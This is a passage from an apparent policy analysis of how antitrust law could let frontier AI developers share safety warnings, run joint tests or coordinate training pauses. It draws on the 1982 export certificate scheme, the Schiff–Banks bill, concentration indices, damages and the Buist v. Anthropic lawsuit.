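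In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) uses existing laws on joint research and information sharing as models for new antitrust protection. His March 2026 article suggests amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to allow output limits that demonstrably reduce a risk, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability. The process would have to be transparent, time-limited and open to review. He also suggests a new exemption modelled on the 2015 cybersecurity law.

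In June, Felstead added a solution that is simpler in principle, a law requiring developers to stop when their models cross specified thresholds. Companies would not be conspiring by obeying the same law, but Congress would have to choose the thresholds, and he saw no sign that it was about to do so.

A bill in Congress, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), follows the cybersecurity model. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it in the Senate on July 23, and members of both parties introduced it in the House. It covers six kinds of risk, including theft of models by China and other named adversaries, help with weapons of mass destruction, and loss of human control over AI.

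Companies could exchange information or assistance about these risks without breaking antitrust law. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI, provided they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not need the department's approval, and the bill sets no waiting period.

The exemption is a defence that the companies would have to prove in court. They would need to show that they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk, with no more than an insubstantial part of the action serving other ends. This could be difficult to show if they had agreed to pause training. A company that stops an expensive training run saves money, and if its closest rivals stop too, it keeps its place in the market. A plaintiff would argue that these gains were part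 of the purpose. If the defence failed, the companies would still face treble damages. Exporters registered under the Webb-Pomerene Act also learned only in court whether their exemption applied.

The Attorney General could seek an injunction if the companies failed to prove their defence. Even if they proved it, a court could stop the arrangement if it was reasonably likely to increase AI security risks overall, for example by letting a less careful foreign lab take the lead during a pause. The bill exempts the notice from public disclosure and lets the department use it only for injunction cases, so customers might not learn of a pause from the government.

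The bill expressly denies protection to price fixing, market division and boycotts, but this exclusion applies only to the exchange of information and assistance. An agreement to fix prices during a pause would almost certainly fail the purpose test anyway. It is less clear how a court would treat companies that divided a slowdown between them, with one delaying its coding model and another its biology model.

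Google supports the bill. Its statement, published by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), mentions threat intelligence, standards and benchmarks but not coordinated delays. Earlier in 2026, senators secured a narrow AI exemption in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). No exemption appears to have become law by mid-November, when the Chamber's experts were still debating whether Congress should pass one.

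The table compares the existing routes with the main proposals.

| Route or proposal | Official approval in advance | Effect on private suits | Could it cover a pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Justice states its intentions | None | Yes, if Justice had no objection |
| Notice of a joint research venture | None | Single damages and the rule of reason | No |
| Safe harbours in new guidelines | None for individual agreements | None | Probably not |
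| Felstead's change to the joint research law | Some form of review | Single damages and the rule of reason | Yes, if linked to a specific risk |
| Schiff and Banks's bill | None, but notice before a delay | A full defence if companies prove their purpose | Yes |

None of these combines individual approval in advance with protection against private suits, except perhaps Felstead's amendment, which does not specify who would review a pause or when. The Schiff and Banks bill, Felstead's two 2026 articles and the Just Security article do not mention the 1982 Act.

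## Applying the certificate design to AI safety agreements

Suppose five American AI developers, each with a fifth of the market, want to warn each other about dangerous findings, run the same tests on their models, and stop training when a model fails. They could not get a certificate of review for most of this plan because the 1982 Act covers only exports, but Congress could copy the scheme into a new law. Nobody seems to have published an analysis of how the Act's provisions would work for AI safety agreements, so conclusions about such a law are mostly inferences from the Act's terms and record.

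### Why the 1982 Act does not cover most of the plan

The International Trade Administration does not ordinarily count American production as export trade. Training a model in an American data centre looks like production, and the finished model usually serves both American and foreign customers. An agreement not to train or release it therefore restricts domestic supply. The developers could agree to withhold the model only from foreign customers, which might count as export trade. But the model would still be on sale in the United States, so the agreement would do little to reduce the danger.

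The Act may have one narrow use for AI companies. Selling a foreign customer access to a model is probably an exported service, and certificates can cover joint refusals to deal. American developers could apply for permission to share information about foreign accounts that seem to be distilling their models, and to cut those accounts off together, though no developer appears to have applied. But Chinese labs have used deceptive techniques to reach American models, according to Just Security, and if a lab poses as an American customer, the developers can't tell whether their certificate covers its account.

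The International Trade Administration, which runs the certificate programme, has separately invited AI companies to export together. Its *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) seeks groups that can sell foreign buyers a complete package, from chips to finished applications. The first round closed on June 30. The call lists introductions to foreign governments, a place at programme events, priority in export licensing, and referrals for federal financing as benefits of official designation, but it does not list antitrust protection. The Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* page lists much the same benefits. A consortium could presumably also apply for a certificate, but only for its foreign business.

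### Standards that count only competition

An AI law modeled on the Act would drop the standard on resale in the United States and apply the others to American sales. Officials would ask whether an agreement substantially lessened competition, unreasonably affected prices or treated competitors unfairly.

An agreement to share findings about dangers could qualify for a certificate, because a warning about a jailbreak and how to block it doesn't limit anyone's sales. The certificate would have to bar members from sharing release dates, prices and spare computing capacity. An independent body could receive each warning, remove the commercial details and pass it on, much as the third party in the pecan exporters' scheme shows members only combined figures. The body could also warn developers outside the group, who might otherwise complain that their larger rivals had kept a safety fix to themselves.

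A shared test could also pass review if each company decided for itself what to do with the result. If the companies promised to withhold any model that failed, officials would have to treat the promise as a limit on output.

A pause would almost certainly fail the Act's standards. It works by keeping new models off the market, and without new competitors, existing models would probably stay expensive for longer. Officials could not weigh a prevented disaster against these effects, even if they were sure the pause had prevented one.

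A new law would therefore need a safety test. The engineers' case would not prevent this, because Congress can put safety ahead of competition for a specified danger.

One model is the national-interest test in the AI export programme. Commerce considers a proposal's security risks and its contribution to the programme's goals, with no fixed scoring formula. This discretion is tolerable when officials are choosing which packages to promote abroad, but it is poorly suited to granting legal protection. A court could hardly tell whether officials had applied the test correctly, and a new administration could reach the opposite result on the same facts.

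One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also objected that weighing safety against competition is beyond the antitrust agencies' remit and expertise. The expert added that accepting one outside factor could lead to accepting many others, depending on the social and economic goals of the day.

A necessity test would avoid much of this weighing. Officials would ask whether a model had crossed a danger threshold written into the certificate, whether each company acting alone would fail to deal with the danger, and whether a shorter or narrower restriction would be enough. Schiff and Banks's bill in the U.S. Senate could supply the list of dangers, which includes AI that improves itself in ways that create other serious risks. Officials could also apply the bill's test of whether an arrangement would increase AI security risks overall before approving it, when a mistake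 would do less harm.

### Concentration

Any agreement among the leading developers would fail the threshold test that officials use for competitors. Five developers with 20 percent of the market each give a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index of 5 × 20² = 2,000. Treating them as one firm raises the index to 100² = 10,000. Combining even two of them would raise it by far more than the 50 points that the 1984 merger guidelines tolerated in a highly concentrated market.

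| Developers taking part | Index if they count as one firm | Increase | Developers outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,800 | 800 | 3 |
| 3 | 4,400 | 2,400 | 2 |
| 4 | 6,800 | 4,800 | 1 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 8,000 | 0 |

The index measures only the size of the participants, so these numbers are the same whether the developers warn each other about a jailbreak or stop all training. This complicates certifying an exchange of warnings but need not prevent it. Officials could discount the index, as they did for the chlorine and caustic soda producers, and conclude that the warnings gave nobody control over prices.

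Developers who wanted to pause could not point to a small market share, as the chlorine and caustic soda producers could. If three of the five stopped, customers could turn to the other two, as competition officials prefer, but those two could go on building what the others had judged too dangerous. Covering more of the market makes a pause better for safety but harder to justify under a test of market share. A new law would do better to use market concentration to decide how strict the conditions should be.

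The withdrawn guidelines on competitor collaborations would not have helped much either. One of their safety zones covered groups with a combined market share of up to 20 percent, and any two of the five developers would together have twice that. Another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts outside the collaboration could serve as close substitutes. Two of the five developers could have qualified, but three could not, because only two rivals would have remained outside. Felstead also doubted that these limits would suit frontier developers.

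### Ninety days and the pace of AI

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the length of software tasks AI can complete on its own doubles roughly every four months, as Felstead reports. At that pace, models could handle tasks about 67 percent longer by the end of a 90-day review. One of the fruit exporters' amendments took 165 days to review, and by the end of a review that long, models could handle tasks more than two and a half times as long.

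Developers also release new models quickly. Anthropic previewed Mythos in April 2026. By August, Just Security was also discussing Anthropic's Fable, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If developers had applied for permission to coordinate the release of Mythos on the day of its preview, they would have waited until July for a decision.

In its AI export programme, Commerce aims to check a proposal for completeness within 14 business days and decide within another 60 calendar days. The total, about 80 days, is not much shorter than the time allowed for a certificate review.

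The delay matters much less if officials approve a procedure in advance. Export certificates already work this way, since members can agree on prices for any number of later sales. A certificate for a pause could follow Alaga and Schuett's scheme and list the tests, who runs them, the danger thresholds, how long a pause may last and what ends it. If a model failed a test, the developers could pause the same day without seeking further approval. For warnings about jailbreaks, a standing certificate would probably be enough.

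Responding to a danger that nobody foresaw would still require an amendment to the certificate. If officials refused the amendment, companies that had stopped training while they waited would have no protection for those weeks. A new law could temporarily protect new restrictions from the day of filing, perhaps for 30 days, after which the protection would lapse unless officials had approved the restrictions. This would combine the advance notice in Schiff and Banks's bill with the approval that the bill lacks.

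Annual reports would come too late. If the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year, so a report on last year's models would be of little use for judging current risks. Participants would need to report whenever a pause began or ended. Unlike an export certificate, an AI safety certificate should also expire, which would fit the time limits in Felstead's proposal for pauses.

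### Who would have to agree

Commerce can examine the market for pecans with a small staff, but judging whether a pause is necessary requires understanding what a model can do. The lead agency would need people who can test models, or a reliable outside body to test them. The Justice Department could then consider only whether the restriction went further than the danger required. This division of work would also partly answer the objection that antitrust officials lack the expertise to judge safety.

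The Attorney General's silence should not count as agreement the way it does for export certificates. That rule did little harm when companies were setting an export price for caustic soda, but an AI pause would affect millions of American customers, and someone at the Justice Department should have to take responsibility for approving it.

Approval could be hard to get. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Antitrust Division, said he wanted America to be a giant in AI but did not want companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration". His remark concerned current law, and the administration's later "moat-digging" comment, reported by Law360, concerned a broad exemption, so neither shows that officials would reject a narrow certificate. But they do suggest that getting a pause approved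 would require very strong evidence.

The Attorney General's veto also makes long commitments fragile. If a new Attorney General forced a revocation during a pause, the developers would probably all restart at once. A new law might require the department seeking revocation to publish its reasons, and give the companies a short period to end the pause in an orderly way.

### Public terms and named members

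Publishing the members' names and a summary of the plan, as Commerce does for exporters, seems better for a pause than the secret notices in Schiff and Banks's bill. Customers and smaller developers could object before the agreement took effect, and outsiders could later check whether the companies had kept to it.

Some facts should stay confidential for a while. Announcing that a model had failed a biological weapons test would tell malicious users which model to try to steal. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, developers likewise hold back related research during a pause. Officials could publish the procedure when they approve it and release the details of each pause after the developers have dealt with the danger.

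A certificate that names its members suits agreements on warnings and common tests, because each participant knows whether it is protected. But the leading developers could use membership to exclude others. The Just Security article notes that the Frontier Model Forum includes neither SpaceXAI nor any startup. A new law should therefore let any developer that accepts the same tests and limits join, and should protect a new member as soon as it files.

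Foreign developers are harder to include, even though export certificates can have foreign members. A Chinese lab would gain little from protection against American lawsuits, and it would have to open its work to inspectors. American officials might also not want it in the group. The AI export programme excludes companies from countries of concern, and the bill lets companies cooperate against dangers that include theft and distillation by China.

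Foreign competition law would remain a serious risk. A joint export price mainly affects buyers abroad, whereas a pause would affect both Americans and foreigners, and European subscribers could complain that they had lost a better model. European authorities could read the terms in the published certificate. The EU's antitrust chief has said that competition reduces the risk from AI, so the companies could not count on sympathy there. Joint testing looks safer, since an EU regulation quoted by Felstead describes research cooperation as likely to promote technical progress. For a pause, the developers would need parallel approval in each large market, or governments would have to agree to recognise each other's certificates.

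### Damages with millions of customers

Single damages discourage lawsuits when the loss is not much larger than the cost of suing. In a class action for subscribers, the combined loss could be much larger. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 million people pay $20 a month, a six-month pause reduces the value of their subscriptions by 10 percent, and each side spends $10 million on the case. Each subscriber loses $12, and together they lose $240 million. However, a court might well find no loss at all.

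Without a certificate, the subscribers could win $720 million, so suing would be worthwhile with as little as a 1.4 percent chance of winning (10 / (720 + 10) = 0.014). With single damages and a rule that losing plaintiffs pay both sides' costs, they would need a 7.7 percent chance (20 / (240 + 20) = 0.077). The detergent maker with a $10 million loss needed a 37.5 percent chance. The 1982 Act's protections would therefore deter far fewer suits over a pause than over an export deal, and the developers would still risk $240 million in damages.

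The rule on costs might also deter strong suits. Courts do not normally bill millions of people who never chose to sue, and the four subscribers representing them could not pay $10 million. The rule would deter only weak suits if the subscribers' lawyers could promise to cover the bill. Otherwise, hardly anyone would dare to represent the class, even with a strong case.

If plaintiffs challenged the presumption of lawfulness under a safety test, a judge or jury might have to decide years later whether a model had been dangerous enough to justify a pause. The developers would know this in advance. A successful pause would make the danger look smaller, because no harm would have occurred.

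A new law could bar damages for certified conduct and let customers sue only to stop it. The drawback is that customers would bear the losses if officials certified conduct by mistake, although subscribers can cancel a service they think has stopped improving, an option that buyers of an overpriced chemical often lack. A milder version would keep single damages but make the officials' finding of danger binding unless the developers had misled them.

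### What low uptake predicts

The 69 certificate holders in 2024 were a tiny fraction of American exporters. For AI developers, the number of certificates would be a poor measure of a similar law's success, because one certificate could cover all five developers. A single well-used agreement might also achieve more than a dozen on trivial subjects would.

The best-supported explanation for the low number of export certificates is that most exporters saw little antitrust risk. This explanation also applies only partly to AI developers, because they sell to Americans and no law like the FTAIA places their safety agreements outside the Sherman Act. The export record therefore gives little reason to expect that developers planning a pause would decide they do not need a certificate.

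But it may be a good guide for low-risk agreements. If a company's lawyers already think warning a rival about a jailbreak is legal, the company may skip the application, as small exporters did. Miller's view of the existing routes supports this.

The leading AI developers most resemble large producers in concentrated industries, which seldom applied for certificates, possibly because they feared disclosing their plans to the Justice Department. AI developers would have at least as much to lose, because an application for a certificate covering a pause would have to describe unreleased models, failed tests and planned release dates.

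The slowdown lawsuit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, adds a reason for caution. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite this sequence as evidence that the companies understood the antitrust risk and went ahead anyway.

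A plaintiff could present a certificate application as evidence that the applicants doubted their conduct was legal. The 1982 Act bans using a denial as evidence, but that ban does not obviously cover the application. A new law for AI safety agreements should explicitly bar using applications this way, or careful lawyers may advise their clients not to apply.

Slow amendments and the remaining private claims could also deter developers. So could the example of the chlorine and caustic soda producers, whose certificate a court cancelled for nearly 13 months. An exporter can sell on its own during such a gap, but developers in the middle of a pause would have to either restart or risk treble damages by continuing the pause.

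A pause would need all five AI developers to take part, a weakness that export ventures mostly lack. The pecan exporters, for example, can bid together even if some growers stay out. If each developer had an independent 80 percent chance of agreeing to apply, the chance that all five would apply would be only 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. Their decisions would not really be independent, since each would watch the others, and this could make them all more likely to apply or all less likely. A law could therefore produce no certificate for a pause even if most of the developers wanted one.

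Whether companies start doing useful things they avoid now would be a better measure than the number of certificates. For example, if the Frontier Model Forum's members get a certificate and still have not discussed how to counter distillation a year later, antitrust law was probably not the main obstacle.

### Would it do enough?

A sceptic could still think the design too weak after all these changes, because a certificate permits cooperation but cannot compel it. The least careful developer can stay out, and a holder can surrender its certificate at any time. Foreign competitors are also close behind. In testimony quoted by Just Security, the Frontier Model Forum's director put the American lead at four to six months, so a much longer pause could let a foreign lab outside the agreement take the lead.

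On this view, Congress should instead enact the legal duty to stop that Felstead described, which would bind every developer in the United States. A certificate law would also have to pass Congress, so it saves less political effort than it might seem to. The 2015 cybersecurity law was enacted 20 months after the agencies' first guidance, long enough for five doublings at the pace METR measured.

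The argument is convincing for a long pause. But with a certificate, officials could approve thresholds proposed by developers and testers, and revise them as the evidence changed, without a new act of Congress each time. Voluntary agreements could also show which tests work before anyone makes them compulsory. A mandate seems less necessary for warnings and common tests, because the companies benefit from most of that cooperation.

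Felstead writes that a developer's general counsel has to think about years of litigation, including treble damages, class actions and suits by state attorneys general, who are not bound by federal enforcement decisions. A certificate on the 1982 model would remove the treble damages and the state suits but not the class actions, so companies' willingness to use it for a pause might depend on whether Congress also dealt with class actions.

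### Would it shelter a cartel?

The opposite concern is that the design would weaken competition too much. Export certificates mostly let American firms charge foreigners more. A certificate for AI would restrain competition for American customers in a market with a few large sellers, where cartels form most easily. To coordinate a pause, developers would need to know each other's computing capacity and planned release date for the next model. That information would also help them avoid competing hard after the pause ended.

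Good intentions would not settle the antitrust question. The plaintiffs in *Buist* do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. According to Huamani, they do not object to a company slowing down on its own and oppose only what they call a "shortcut", in which collective restraint replaces individual accountability.

Godoy reported that Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, objected to an exemption combined with new regulation. Without new regulation, a certificate binds only its members. If the leading companies paused, a startup or a foreign lab could keep going and take their customers, so a pause would be a poor way to protect a monopoly unless outsiders were far behind. Ferguson's concern is more serious if members refuse to deal with companies that reject their tests, or persuade Congress to make those tests compulsory. A new law should exclude such refusals from any certificate,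 but it cannot prevent members from persuading Congress.

Certification would control abuse better than the bill's system of notices, in which companies judge their own purpose and a court may disagree years later. Under certification, officials would see the terms before anyone acted on them. They could forbid discussion of prices, customers and product plans. They could also have an independent auditor collect the sensitive data and tell the developers only whether to stop or resume. If the auditor ran the tests as well, no company could trigger a pause merely because it had fallen behind.

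These conditions would work only if officials could check what the companies told them. Katz had the same worry about export certificates. AI developers know far more about their unreleased models than any official does. Before approving a pause, the government would need its own access to the models and would need to question the applicants separately about what they had already discussed.
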